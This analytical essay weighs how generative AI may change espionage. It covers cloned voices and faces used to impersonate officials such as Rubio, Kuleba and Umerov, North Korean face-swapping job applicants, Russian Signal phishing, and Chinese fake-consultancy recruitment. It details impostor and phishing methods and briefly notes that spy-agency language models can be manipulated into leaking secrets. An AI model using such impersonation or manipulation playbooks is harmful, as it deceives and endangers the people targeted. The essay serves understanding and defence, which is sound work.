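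Cover is the more important of the two replies because the paper cup works only for someone nobody is watching. It is also harder to achieve. Ignatius reports that officers posing as bankers or consultants have become easier to spot, since they need an authentic online history without gaps. Harding adds that a border guard with Google Maps can quiz a traveller about the route to a childhood school. Generative AI can write ten years of posts in an afternoon, but it cannot easily make a new account look ten years old to the company that hosts it. A service can start building identities a decade early, or recruit people who already have real careers in business. Both are slow and expensive, so neither would let a service quickly replace many exposed officers.

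Mulligan's replies thus make it plausible that some face-to-face spying will survive in heavily watched cities, but not that it will increase. SCSP, which calls the classic methods "untenably risky", would respond to the same cameras by moving early conversations online. The two approaches can coexist if officers find potential sources online and meet in person only the few who are worth the risk.

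### Signs to look for

A return to older methods would show first in how intelligence services allocate money and staff, which is mostly secret. The public signs from the CIA are mixed. Intelligence Online's *À Langley, John Ratcliffe muscle les opérations au détriment de l'analyse* (2026) reports that the agency has strengthened operations at the expense of analysis, as Mulligan might hope. But a director who wants more aggressive operations would do that with or without AI. SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reports that Ratcliffe, the CIA director, has also made offensive hacking a core mission, which is a move toward technical collection.

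Trials should be more informative. If Mulligan is right, spying cases from the late 2020s onwards should feature more dead drops, brush passes and personal meetings and fewer messaging apps, even when the service first found the source online. Such a trend would be hard to interpret, because a run of convictions involving dead drops might mean either that services had gone back to the method or that cameras were now catching the people who used it.

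If Mulligan is right, we should also expect services to drop more sources for fabricating intelligence, and governments to become less willing to act on an intercepted call until a person has confirmed it. The argument would be weaker if services ran important sources for years by phone alone, or if leaders kept basing major decisions on intercepts after convincing fakes had become common.

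## The case that AI will change little

SCSP and Mulligan disagree about how AI will change espionage, but both expect large changes. A third view is that very little will change, because intelligence services are short of people who have access to secrets and will risk prison or death to pass them on. Services also lack safe ways to check whether such people are genuine. They have never been short of the words, voices and false identities that AI can produce.

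The best evidence that AI will change little comes from the Cold War. In Moscow, the CIA and MI6 had advanced listening devices and spy cameras that cost a million dollars, yet they ran only a handful of sources there, mostly volunteers, and never regained a significant advantage over the KGB. Cunliffe (2023), in *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage*, uses this history to ask whether the internet will help the two agencies more than the cameras did.

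The simplest limit is access. Suppose forty people attend the meetings where a government decides whether to go to war. Software that can talk to 10,000 people at once still has only forty worth talking to, and they may never answer strangers online. Trust is harder to measure but limits services just as much. Ames gave the KGB his list after Cherkashin asked how to keep him safe, and the question mattered because Cherkashin could act on the answer. A chatbot could ask the same question just as warmly, but Ames would still have needed to believe that someone behind it could protect him.

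### The tradecraft paradox

Cunliffe considers the narrow problem of how American and British officers could recruit senior officials who live in Moscow or Beijing. Many of these officials cannot travel abroad, so officers cannot wait to meet them somewhere safer. Both cities are so heavily surveilled that any approach is dangerous, and an officer needs good reason to trust a target before trying one. But the officer can build that trust only through contact, and has no safe way to make contact. Cunliffe calls this the tradecraft paradox.

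The officer mainly fears a dangle, someone the other side's counterintelligence service offers as bait. A simple formula captures the reasoning, though Cunliffe does not give one. Let p be the probability that the target is genuine, G the gain from a genuine source and L the loss from walking into a trap. An approach is worthwhile only if pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means p must exceed L / (G + L). The officer needs to be more than 50 percent sure if the loss would equal the gain, and more than 90 percent sure if the loss would be nine times the gain. Heavy surveillance raises L and also prevents the dinners and telephone calls that normally help the officer estimate p.

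Hacking a target's phone can reveal debts, affairs and political doubts from a distance, but security officers who discover the intrusion can leave it in place and feed it false information. The hack may also produce nothing, since some senior Russians reportedly carry only basic phones and take out the battery before they discuss Kremlin politics. Henry Crumpton, a former CIA officer, spent six months on a risky bugging operation that yielded nothing, and decided that in future he would first find out whether the target was talkative.

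Online friendship has similar problems. A 2016 Russian law requires companies to store messages for six months and records of who contacted whom for three years, and the security service can take data from their servers without showing them a warrant. Chinese state media described a low-level source who exchanged messages with a foreign handler for several years on QQ, a Chinese messaging service. That suggests the authorities were slow to notice, but once they had narrowed their search, they used the handler's old messages to identify about forty more suspected spies. A security service can also take over a target's account and answer in the target's name. American officials did this when a Russian officer was pressing a US diplomat by email, and they arranged a meeting with the officer.

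An officer can reduce the exposure by keeping contact short. In a "five-minute pitch", the officer asks someone to spy after little or no prior contact. But a stranger's sudden request puts great pressure on the target, who often refuses, so the officer needs to know even more about the target beforehand.

The paradox applies even to volunteers, although they make the first move. Adolf Tolkachev, later one of the CIA's best sources in Moscow, first approached cars with American number plates at petrol stations. Headquarters thought this so reckless that it suspected he might be under KGB control, and at first refused to let its officers meet him. Today a volunteer can write to the CIA through its website, but a counterintelligence service can also write, posing as a volunteer. Colin Thompson, a former CIA officer, thought that any Russian who wrote in that way was probably setting a trap,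 and was otherwise "a fool who should be ignored." Defense One (2026) reports that the agency has released recruitment videos aimed at people in China, so it seems less dismissive of volunteers there.

The paradox is much weaker in open societies. In 2017 Germany's domestic security service accused China of targeting more than 10,000 Germans through LinkedIn and similar networks, and admitted that it had trouble distinguishing these contacts from ordinary traffic. Cunliffe himself expects online methods to work better outside Moscow and Beijing. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt how much AI can help Western services, but it offers Western officials little reassurance about Chinese or Russian approaches.

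### What fluent conversation changes

Cunliffe's paper, submitted in September 2022, just before chatbots came into wide use, does not discuss software that can hold a conversation. Such software lowers L for the service. If the service uses AI to run a fake persona from abroad and the target turns out to be a trap, no officer is arrested, and the service loses only the persona, which cost almost nothing to create. It can then risk approaching people it knows less about.

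This gain is smaller than it looks, because an officer typing from another country was already safe from arrest. The target is no safer than before, and a service that cares about its sources must count their danger as part of L. Mass production also creates a new risk, because one exposed identity could lead investigators to hundreds of others that use the same software and servers. Iran found the CIA's covert websites in a similar way, because they closely resembled one another.

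An AI could in principle help an officer judge whether an online contact is genuine by talking to the contact for months and watching for inconsistencies. Suppose the officer thinks the contact is equally likely to be genuine or a dangle, meaning bait planted by a counterintelligence service. If 90 percent of genuine contacts and 30 percent of dangles could keep up a convincing conversation for a month, passing that test would raise the odds that the contact is genuine to three to one. But counterintelligence services can use language models too. If 90 percent of dangles could then pass, passing would leave the odds even.

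Mulligan suggests having AI handle the first contact with people who walk into an embassy and offer to spy, most of whom are disturbed, lying or working for the other side. He cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory. If 50 of 1,000 volunteers were genuine, a system that accurate would accept 49 of them, along with 19 false volunteers. If accuracy fell to 80 percent in the field, it would accept 40 genuine volunteers and 190 false ones, and turn away ten people who might have been valuable. Mulligan expects field results to be worse than the laboratory's but does not say by how much. The system also needs to see the volunteer's face, which an anonymous contact will not show and which AI can now fake.

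AI may even make the paradox worse. Online conversations used to be fairly safe because there were so many. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that even the US National Security Agency looked at only about 0.00004 percent of the world's internet traffic. A language model can read far more than human analysts can, so a state that already stores its citizens' messages can search them for signs of recruitment with little effort.

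The paradox therefore still holds for senior officials in Moscow and Beijing. It was never much of an obstacle to recruiting a junior official in an open country, whose messages the government does not store and whose recruitment would bring only a modest gain. AI reduces that obstacle further.

### Do spies and spycatchers gain equally?

Lindsay (2025) makes the clearest recent scholarly case for continuity in *Age of Deception*. Lindsay argues that success in secret statecraft depends less on sophisticated technology than on political context, and that both spies and hackers need clandestine organisations and vulnerable institutions to exploit. New technology helps them and their opponents deceive each other. Lindsay doubts that AI will alter these patterns "because technology did not create these patterns in the first place."

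Healey (2026), reviewing the book in *A First Step to Unpacking Cyber, Deception, and Intelligence Contests*, accepts much of this for sophisticated operations against well-defended targets, but he doesn't think technology must help attackers and defenders equally or at the same time. In 2018 hackers took an average of 2.3 years to exploit a software flaw after someone reported it. By 2026 they took 2.6 days, while organisations still took an average of 243 days to install the patch, barely fewer than before. The comparison with spying is imperfect because loneliness and resentment can't be patched, but that difference hardly favours the defender.

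Healey also objects that Lindsay chose famous, elaborate operations and neglected attackers who depend on quantity. Ransomware gangs, which lock up an organisation's data until it pays, took $602 million from more than 1,800 victims in 2021. They needed only to find enough victims who would pay, not to deceive any particular well-guarded target. Lindsay's argument fits a service that must target one named minister, but Healey's fits better if any clerk in the ministry would do.

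Practitioners who stress continuity often make a similar exception. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI operative, wrote in his newsletter Spies, Lies & Cybercrime in June 2026 that friendship, need, pride, loneliness and resentment trap a source. But he added that a Chinese officer can now begin with a connection request and never leave Beijing. Ujasusi Blog's *HUMINT vs. AI in 2026* (2026), a weaker source, calls AI an accelerator and says that people remain indispensable for recruiting and handling sources. Even Mulligan ends by predicting that a case officer's work "will remain recognizable." The serious claim is that AI will change the first approach much more than what follows, and hardly anyone argues that it will change nothing.

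### Why services may adopt AI slowly

Even if software could recruit sources, services might be reluctant to let it. An officer who asks a commercial chatbot about a foreign official reveals the service's interest in that official to the provider and to anyone who has hacked the provider. Intelligence agencies therefore want models they control. Grey Dynamics' *AI and Espionage* describes one that Microsoft launched for American spies in May 2024, which is entirely cut off from the internet.

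A model cut off from the internet cannot chat with a stranger on a message board. To do so, it has to work outside the secure network, either without the service's secret information about the target or with some of it. Dover, in *The impact of large language models on intelligence*, warns that even the most sophisticated systems are highly vulnerable to manipulation by adversaries, so a suspicious target might coax the model into revealing this information. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) proposes applying the methods of personnel security to AI systems, which would require a service to vet its software as well as its sources.

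The damage a mistake can do also encourages caution. After losing its network in China, the CIA had to rebuild there from almost nothing, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Enduring Value of HUMINT in Countering Russia and China*, which does not settle whether faulty communications or a traitor was to blame. A service that cannot explain a disaster caused by its own people or equipment will be wary of software whose reasoning nobody can reconstruct. SCSP acknowledges that an officer cannot properly check a target proposed by AI if the AI cannot explain its choice.

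SCSP also warns that some veteran officers, and more importantly their sources, may resist relying on technology. People who risk their lives may need to deal directly with another person. A source who discovered that a friend he trusted was a machine might feel betrayed and stop cooperating. No service can guarantee that the deception will stay secret, since an opposing service would have every reason to tell him.

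No one has settled who is to blame if software gets a source killed. *HUMINT* (2026), a survey of technology for human intelligence, lists unclear boundaries of responsibility for AI as one of the field's important gaps. Officers whose careers depend on avoiding disasters therefore have little reason to be the first to use AI.

These obstacles have not slowed every use of AI. Reason's *The Intelligence Community's AI Revolution* describes American spy agencies as rapidly deploying it. But most of the projects the CIA describes in public help analysts, whose errors a colleague can correct before they hurt anyone. Caution should slow AI most in running sources. It will restrain a service less if that service regards its low-level recruits as expendable, because it loses little when software gets them caught.

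### What the sceptical view predicts

If AI changes little, spying cases in the early 2030s should look much like those of the 2010s. Many of the most damaging sources should still be volunteers, and officers should still meet the important ones in person. Dead drops should remain in use but not become more common, whereas Mulligan expects a revival. When investigators seize a recruiter's files, they should find that AI translated messages, corrected grammar and made profile pictures, while a person chose the targets and decided what to ask them for.

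If the sceptics are right, results should also lag behind output. Services might send ten times as many messages and publish ten times as much propaganda, yet recruit few more sources and persuade few more people. Successful sources will be hard to count because they stay hidden for years, but those who are caught should be easier. If a service approached ten times as many people and the number caught passing secrets also rose about tenfold, the sceptics would be wrong, unless counterintelligence had become better at catching them. Even one senior official in Moscow or Beijing whom software had cultivated from the first message to the first secret would show that the tradecraft paradox can be overcome.

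### Five questions that divide the three views

The evidence could favour different views on different questions. For example, a cloned voice might make impersonation much easier without helping anyone recruit a source.

| Question | AI greatly expands spying | AI makes human spies more valuable | AI changes little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does synthetic media make impersonation succeed more often? | Yes, and invented people can win trust on video | Yes, until people stop trusting calls and messages | Only slightly, because ordinary lies already worked on people who did not check |
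| Can recruitment be automated? | Mostly, with an officer making the final decisions | AI can advise, but officers must still earn trust in person | Only the search for targets and the first messages |
| Does more propaganda mean more effect? | Yes, if software tailors it to each person | It mainly makes people doubt everything they receive electronically | No, because producing a message was never the hard part |
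| Do AI agents remove the real bottleneck? | Yes, because officers' time is the main limit | No, because checking information and meeting safely become harder | No, because access, trust and vetting are the main limits |
| Can defenders keep up? | Only if they adopt AI as quickly as their rivals | They become better at watching officers, but careful officers can still get through | Broadly yes, because both sides get the same tools |

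## Whether synthetic voices and faces make impersonation work better

To fool a target, an impostor must use a channel the target accepts, give a believable reason for making contact, and seem to know what the real person would know. On a telephone or video call, the voice and face must also match. Software can now copy both, but how much this helps depends on how often an unconvincing voice or face exposed impostors before.

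### What listeners can hear

People are bad at telling cloned voices from real ones. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played participants a real recording alongside a clone of the same speaker, and participants judged the two to be the same person about 80 percent of the time. When participants heard a single recording and had to judge whether it was real or AI-generated, they correctly identified the AI voices about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

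Lavan and colleagues (2025), in *Voice Clones Sound Realistic But Not (Yet) Hyperrealistic*, played listeners 80 voices, half human and half artificial. Some of the artificial voices were clones of particular people, which consumer software can make from a few minutes of speech. Listeners judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human. On these figures, if an official thinks a call is equally likely to be real or cloned and then judges the voice to be human, the chance that the call is real rises from 50 percent to 52 percent.

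An aide who talks to a minister every week might detect a cloned voice better than these participants, who judged recordings of strangers and could not ask the speaker questions. But the participants knew that some of the voices were fake, and an aide answering the phone is not usually thinking about that. A poor phone line also hides flaws in a clone. The FBI advises the public to listen closely to tone and word choice, but warns that a clone and a real voice can sound nearly identical.

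### Voices of American officials

In mid-June 2025 somebody posing as Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, opened an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, under the display name marco.rubio@state.gov and contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable described in CBS News' *"Unknown actor" using AI to impersonate Rubio, State Department cable shows*, the impostor left voicemails for at least two of them and sent one a text message inviting them to talk on Signal. The impostor probably wanted information or access to accounts, according to the cable. Reuters' *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says* also reports that the voice was artificial.

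The plan made some sense because three months earlier a journalist had revealed that Rubio and other senior officials discussed air strikes in a Signal group, so a foreign minister had reason to believe that Rubio used the app. A Signal user can also type anything as a display name, including something that looks like a government email address. But none of the five appears to have fallen for it. Lee (2025) reports in *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* that one official told the Associated Press the hoaxes had failed and were "not very sophisticated".

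The cable is good evidence that the impostor used AI, although the department published no technical analysis. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible, and the impostor may have been an ordinary criminal. An earlier case is weaker evidence. In May 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that politicians and business executives had received messages and calls from someone posing as Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have obtained the contacts from her personal phone, and some people heard a voice like hers, which AI may have generated. The calls did not come from her number.

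The Rubio calls resembled a wider campaign. The FBI first warned about it in May 2025 and dated it to that April, but the latest version of the warning, *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (FBI, 2025), traces it back to 2023. The impostors posed as cabinet members, White House staff, members of Congress and senior state officials. They usually opened with a text message, talked briefly about something the target knew well, and asked almost at once to move to an encrypted app. There they might offer a meeting with the president or say that a company was considering the target for its board.

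Some impostors then asked about trade and security negotiations, which would interest a foreign service. Others wanted a bank transfer or a copy of a passport. They also asked for introductions to people the target knew, and for a code that would copy the target's contact list to their own device, so each success could supply names and numbers for the next attempt. The campaign may well be the work of several groups with different aims, and CyberScoop described the actors as still unknown when the FBI updated its warning in December 2025.

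AI use is weak evidence that a state is involved, because ordinary criminals have the same tools. In July 2026 the FBI warned that scammers were posing as its staff and approaching people who had already lost money to fraud. According to SC Media's *FBI warns of scammers impersonating agency online* (2026), they used AI-generated videos of senior FBI officials to send victims to fake complaint websites that collected more of their personal details. *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data* (Markovic, 2026) reports a similar warning about the American midterm elections.

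### Faces on a video call

In September 2024 the office of Ben Cardin, who chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, received an email that seemed to come from Dmytro Kuleba, who had resigned as Ukraine's foreign minister earlier that month. The email asked for a video call, and the person who appeared on Zoom looked and sounded like Kuleba. The caller then asked politically charged questions about the coming American election and pressed Cardin on whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia. Cardin and his staff found this out of character, ended the call and alerted the State Department, which confirmed that the caller was not Kuleba.

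The Senate's security office told staff that the attempt stood out for its technical sophistication. Officials never publicly named a culprit. The questions would have suited Russia, as intelligence or as material for an embarrassing video, but also a freelance hoaxer. The face and voice were convincing, and the caller failed because he did not behave like a diplomat who wanted to keep a senator's goodwill. A better-briefed impostor using the same software might have got an answer.

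North Korea is the clearest example of a state using altered faces. It sends thousands of IT workers to find remote jobs with foreign companies, mainly to earn money for the government. The FBI warned in January 2025 that these workers were using face-swapping software in video interviews. They often apply under the stolen identity of a real American. The security company KnowBe4 described hiring one such worker in 2024. He passed four video interviews, and a background check found no problems because the stolen identity was genuine. He had used AI to alter a stock photograph for his application, and the interviewers thought he matched it. The company caught him when the laptop it had sent him began to load malware.

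These interviewers had never met the person whose name the applicant used, so the software had no familiar face to imitate. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, pointed out in 2025 that a changed face instead lets one man interview several times for the same job as different people, and helps him avoid recognition if investigators have circulated his picture. One of its researchers, who had no experience of manipulating images, built a working live disguise in 70 minutes on a five-year-old computer.

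The scheme has also produced something close to espionage. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced that one group of workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies, and that someone overseas had used one of these jobs to access export-controlled technical files at a Californian defence contractor. But much of the work was physical. Helpers in the United States received the company laptops and kept them running at home so that the workers seemed to be in the country. Without these helpers, even a perfect false face would only have got a worker through the interview.

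### The false Umerov

In May 2026 Deividas Matulionis, the Lithuanian president's chief adviser, took a call from a man who said he was Rustem Umerov, then secretary of Ukraine's National Security and Defence Council. On 1 July the Russian hoaxers Vladimir Kuznetsov and Alexei Stolyarov, known as Vovan and Lexus, published a recording of the call. Matulionis confirmed that the conversation had taken place but told reporters he thought Russian intelligence was behind it, according to Lrytas' *Russian provocateurs deceived Nausėda's advisor* (2026).

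Matulionis knew Umerov and said he had been "almost convinced" that he was speaking to him. Kauno diena's *Matulionis* (2026), which quotes him in Lithuanian, reports him saying that the caller had "apparently" used AI to imitate Umerov's voice. The telephone number also looked right at first, but the Lithuanians later found that only its last four digits were genuine. The subject was plausible too, because Ukrainian drones had been straying into Baltic airspace on their way to targets in Russia, which gave a Ukrainian official good reason to call.

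An official can be fooled even when on guard. LRT's *Lithuania warns of possible provocations after Russian drone allegations* (2026) quotes Matulionis on 19 May warning of "very serious provocations" over those same drones and saying that the threat included Russia's special services. The public accounts do not give the day of the call, so he may have taken it despite having already issued the warning, or issued the warning because of the call.

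His suspicion of AI is reasonable, but it is weak evidence, because the pair have long managed without it. The Moscow Times' *Notorious Russian Pranksters Foiled in Latest Hoax* (2021) lists Prince Harry, Justin Trudeau and Emmanuel Macron among their earlier victims. It also describes their failed attempt to set up a conference call in the name of Leonid Volkov, an aide to the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Later that month, politicians in several European countries said they had held video calls with a deepfake of Volkov, but the hoaxers told The Verge that they had used only make-up and a resemblance to him. EUvsDisinfo, the European Union's project on Russian disinformation, describes a more recent video call to Reza Pahlavi, the exiled son of Iran's last shah, in which Stolyarov wore a false moustache and called himself Adolf.

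The caller obtained little information. Nasha Niva's *Lithuanian President's Advisor Falls Victim to Russian Pranksters* (2026) reports that Matulionis talked about Lithuania's support for Ukraine, its plans for stronger air defences and its wish to bring in Ukrainian counter-drone experts. He said he had disclosed nothing confidential. The caller also proposed regular Zoom calls between Ukrainian officials and the Baltic presidents' advisers, which would have been far more useful to an intelligence service than a single conversation. The Lithuanians then checked with their Ukrainian counterparts, and the plan went no further.

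The recording itself may have been the main goal. Estonia's public broadcaster reported that Madis Roll, an adviser to the Estonian president, had confirmed a similar call, according to razomua.media's *AI Voiced Umerov, and an Advisor Believed It*. Russian state media used the recording at once. RT en Español's *Asesor presidencial estonio cae en una broma y ofrece ayuda a Kiev* (2026) said the adviser had offered to help Kyiv attack St Petersburg. In the passage RT quotes, Roll asks to hear about any problems with coordination, but RT inserted the words "of the attacks" after "coordination".

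EUvsDisinfo regards the pair's calls as part of the Kremlin's influence operations, and the timing of this call supports that view. But nobody has publicly proven that a Russian service ordered the call or supplied the voice, or that the voice was made with AI. Still, state involvement and the use of AI are both likely enough that Baltic officials should assume them when planning.

Impostors have continued to use Umerov's name. After he became head of Ukraine's foreign intelligence service, he warned on 28 October 2026 that strangers were writing to diplomats in his name to ask about international negotiations. InternetUA's *Умєров поскаржився на шахраїв, які пишуть від його імені дипломатам* (2026) links the messages to talks about a meeting between Ukraine, the United States and Russia on a ceasefire. Nobody has claimed that these written messages involved AI.

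### Russian impersonation in plain text

The Russian operations with the firmest attribution don't use voice. In March 2026 the FBI and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, reported in *Russian Intelligence Services Target Commercial Messaging Application Accounts* that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had broken into thousands of accounts on messaging apps, mainly Signal. The hackers posed as Signal's support service in messages to officials, soldiers, politicians and journalists, warned of suspicious activity and asked for a verification code. Anyone who sent the code could lose the account. In another version, the victim clicked a link or scanned a QR code that quietly connected the hacker's device to the account, and both could then read the messages.

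The sample messages are clumsy. One tells the user that suspicious activity "have led to data leak", a mistake a current language model would have corrected. Another asks for the code while warning the reader not to give it to anyone, even Signal's employees. The FBI and CISA call phishing, the general term for such deceptive messages, one of the least sophisticated ways to break in, but still an effective one.

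By June the hackers had improved the method. Muncaster (2026), in *FBI Sounds Alarm Over Russian Intelligence Signal Phishing*, describes an updated warning that several groups, including military hackers and officers of Russia's domestic security service, the FSB, were now asking users for the key that restores their saved messages. With this key the hackers could read old conversations as well as new ones. The key still works if the victim opens a new account with the same phone number, unless the victim generates a new key. In November UNN's *Hackers linked to the FSB are targeting European journalists and politicians* (2026) reported a campaign through both Signal and Telegram and linked it to an FSB unit.

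Russian hackers also pose as particular people. On 2 November 2026 the Hungarian journalist Szabolcs Panyi received an email under the name of Géza Jeszenszky, Hungary's foreign minister from 1990 to 1994, offering information he might find interesting. Panyi replied that he was interested and received a document with a blurred preview. Its file name referred to the relationship between two people, identified by initials, and one set of initials matched his own. Panyi (2026) reports in *FSB Hackers Impersonated Hungary's Ex-Foreign Minister to Target Kremlin Critics* that the targets also included former state secretaries and a former deputy director of Hungary's foreign intelligence service.

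Panyi had always corresponded with Jeszenszky over Gmail, but this message came from Proton Mail, an encrypted service that he thought an 85-year-old was unlikely to use. He asked Jeszenszky about it in their old Gmail conversation. Jeszenszky replied that he had sent no such document, then wrote from his own Proton Mail account to show that he had one. Panyi's reason for suspicion was therefore mistaken, and he avoided being deceived only because he checked through a channel he already trusted.

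In another campaign, which began in April 2025, hackers invented a State Department official instead of impersonating a real one. The fake official invited researchers, activists, journalists and former diplomats to a meeting and asked them to connect an application to their Gmail accounts. The State Department cable about the false Rubio described this campaign as unrelated and warned that the application would almost certainly have given the hackers lasting access to the targets' mail. Security companies attributed the campaign to hackers associated with the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

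The cases fall into the four groups as follows. A case counts as "proven" if a government body or the deceived organisation investigated it and reported that AI was used, because outsiders have rarely seen the files.

| | AI use proven | AI use not proven |
|---|---|---|
| State author known | North Korean job applicants: wages, and through one job export-controlled files | Messages from false Signal support: thousands of accounts. False Jeszenszky: nothing from Panyi. Invented State Department official: results not public |
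| State author not known | False Rubio: apparently nothing. Other impersonated US officials: results not public. False Kuleba (AI very likely): part of one conversation | False Umerov by telephone: a recording to publish. False Umerov in writing: results not public. False Wiles: results not public |

### What a clone adds

A cloned voice prevents the target from detecting an impostor by ear. This matters only when the target knows the real voice, because any confident speaker can play a minister to someone who has never heard the minister talk. People who know the voice, such as close aides and foreign counterparts, are often the ones most worth deceiving. Before cloning, an impostor who wanted to fool Matulionis would have needed a very poor phone connection or a gifted mimic with a Ukrainian accent.

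Clones also work best when they copy people who have often spoken in public. Anyone can find hours of recordings of Rubio or Umerov online. A case officer who has avoided being recorded is much harder to copy, because a rival service would first have to record a meeting or tap a phone. Posing as a case officer to trick a source is therefore harder than posing as a foreign minister, though a security service that already listens to the officer's calls has the recordings it needs.

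A cloned voice or face does not give an impostor an account or phone number that the target already trusts. The impostor posing as Rubio wrote from a new account, the one posing as Wiles called from the wrong number, and the one posing as Umerov used a number that only partly matched his. An impostor also needs a plausible reason for the call and knowledge of what the two people recently discussed.

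How much a cloned voice helps an impostor depends on how many targets find the call plausible. Suppose an impostor calls 100 officials posing as a minister, and 40 of them accept that the minister might call from an unfamiliar number about this subject. If a human mimic convinces 20 of the 40 and a clone convinces 36, the clone nearly doubles the number deceived. If half of those convinced then check with the minister's office, the mimic is left with 10 victims and the clone with 18. Even a perfect clone could not convince more than 40. If the impostor had instead taken over the minister's real account, perhaps 90 officials would accept a written message from it, with no voice at all.

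These numbers are invented, but they suggest why Russian services put effort into stealing accounts. A stolen account also contains years of messages, which show the thief what the two people talk about and how they address each other. The most dangerous combination would be a stolen account, its message history and a voice clone that could leave a message or answer if the target rang back. No public case yet shows a service using all three, although each exists separately. The impostors the FBI described were already asking for contact lists.

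### Which forecast the cases favour

The impersonation cases so far best fit the sceptical forecast. Hackers who posed as a help desk in ungrammatical messages compromised thousands of accounts, the most in any of these cases. The best-documented voice clone reached five people and seems to have fooled none. The pranksters Vovan and Lexus deceived a president and a prime minister years before voice cloning was easy, as one would expect if targets are usually fooled because they don't check who is calling, rather than because the voice sounds right.

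The sceptics' case is weaker when the target knows the speaker, as Matulionis did. If the voice he heard was a clone, it got a hostile caller through a conversation in which an ordinary actor would probably have been found out within a minute. Cardin also failed to detect a false face and voice, and noticed only that the questions were strange. Both men reported what had happened, but successful clones are the least likely to be reported. Impostors had been posing as American officials since 2023, two years before the FBI first warned the public, and people do not usually keep up a method for that long unless it works or takes almost no money or effort.

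The North Korean workers are the best support for SCSP's forecast of much larger scale, because a state is repeatedly using altered faces and one worker can use them to pose as several applicants. But the scheme makes most of its money from the work these people do once hired, and it still needs a person at the keyboard and a helper with a house full of laptops. A clone has not yet replaced the officer in any proven state operation against a named official. In the false Umerov's case, the caller still had to discuss air defence with someone who works on the subject professionally.

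Mulligan expects people to stop trusting calls and messages and to meet in person instead. The people who caught the impostors did become suspicious, but none of them needed a meeting to check who had contacted them. Panyi used an old email conversation, the Lithuanians contacted Kyiv, and Cardin's staff turned to the State Department. Electronic channels were still good enough when the target, rather than the impostor, chose them.

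## Whether recruitment can be automated

Recruitment is a harder test of what software can do than impersonation, because a case officer may need someone's trust for ten years rather than ten minutes. The best public evidence concerns China. Its intelligence services look for officials, soldiers and analysts on job sites, and American and British agencies have described their methods in unusual detail. Russian and Iranian services have hired strangers over messaging apps to set fires and spray graffiti, which takes much less trust.

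### Thirteen firms that did not exist

On 10 June 2026 the FBI seized 13 websites belonging to supposed consulting firms and peace foundations, such as Centrik Global Consulting and Gulf Peace Foundation. According to the Justice Department, suspected Chinese agents had been creating the sites since November 2023 to reach Americans who held, or had once held, a security clearance. The details come from an affidavit the FBI filed to get the seizure warrants. The Washington Times (2026) reported that two of the suspects were overseas, so a court may never test the allegations.

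The operators advertised vague jobs such as "Senior Analyst" on hiring sites, including Upwork and Wellfound. The adverts led to the fake firms' websites, where the operators said that unnamed clients wanted the expertise of government and military staff. Contracts and confidentiality agreements made the firms look real. The operators paid well for research reports and pressed recruits for "insider" information, which some could supply only by breaching their official duties. They talked to recruits over Telegram and other encrypted apps, and paid them in cryptocurrency or from online accounts under false names.

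A week before the seizures, the domestic security agencies of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) had described the same routine in a joint bulletin. *Safeguarding Our Secrets*, the copy published by New Zealand's security service (NZSIS), lists the steps in order. The recruiter posts an advert and ranks the résumés by each applicant's likely access to sensitive information. Any interview takes place online, and the recruiter may ask about government contacts or, if the applicant is in the armed forces, about their unit and home base. The applicant then writes a trial report on a subject such as defence in the Indo-Pacific. Next, the recruiter says that the client needs more privileged information and moves the conversation to a more "secure" app. Recruits are paid from a few hundred to several thousand dollars a report, often from the account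 of someone they have never dealt with.

The trial report serves the same purpose as the internal telephone directory in the older method of recruitment, but these recruits may never learn that they are working for an intelligence service. Many have no secrets to give, but the Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Professional networking sites and online job platforms being used* (2026) explains that even small pieces of unclassified information can do damage once a service combines them with more sensitive reporting.

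### Which parts were synthetic

The FBI listed AI-generated photographs among the operators' methods, along with invented people and stolen identities. AI probably helped to make the websites too. intelNews' *Probe uncovers network of fake websites enticing Westerners to spy for China* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The Guardian*, describes the sites as AI-generated. One of them copied the name, logo and text of Horizzen, a real consultancy in Brisbane. Horizzen learned that something was wrong when people began emailing and calling to apply for jobs it had never advertised.

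The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank in Washington, found four more suspicious sites in the weeks after the seizures. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) reports that all four were registered in 2026 and built with Lovable, an AI tool for making websites. The sites were carelessly made. One gave the registration number of an unrelated London charity, telephone numbers that regulators reserve for film and television, and "recent" publications dated months in the future. Its staff page also had a stray line of Chinese repeating an employee's job title. FDD could not firmly connect the four sites to Chinese intelligence.

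By November the count was much higher, with an investigation having uncovered more than 100 suspicious sites, according to *The Spies In Your LinkedIn Inbox?* (Singh, 2026). CNN conducted the investigation and interviewed 12 people whom the recruiters had contacted, according to a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant (*CNN*, 2026). The targets included journalists and trade consultants as well as officials.

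No publication by the FBI or its partners describes a language model holding the conversations. The bulletin mentions ranking résumés, which a model could do in seconds, but does not specify whether a person or a program does it. AI has therefore been shown to play only a supporting role in the scheme, in making the portraits and probably the web pages.

Job sites had also made it easy for these schemes to reach thousands of people before chatbots could write the adverts. In 2018 Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean working for Chinese intelligence, set up a fake consulting firm and advertised jobs on LinkedIn. According to FDD (2025), a study of a later network, he collected more than 400 résumés, over 90 percent of them from military and government people with clearances. French intelligence reported in 2019 that Chinese operatives had tried to contact more than 4,000 French citizens through social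 networks, and by 2023 the British estimate was 20,000 people on LinkedIn alone. FDD (2025) traced another group of fake firms back to 2021.

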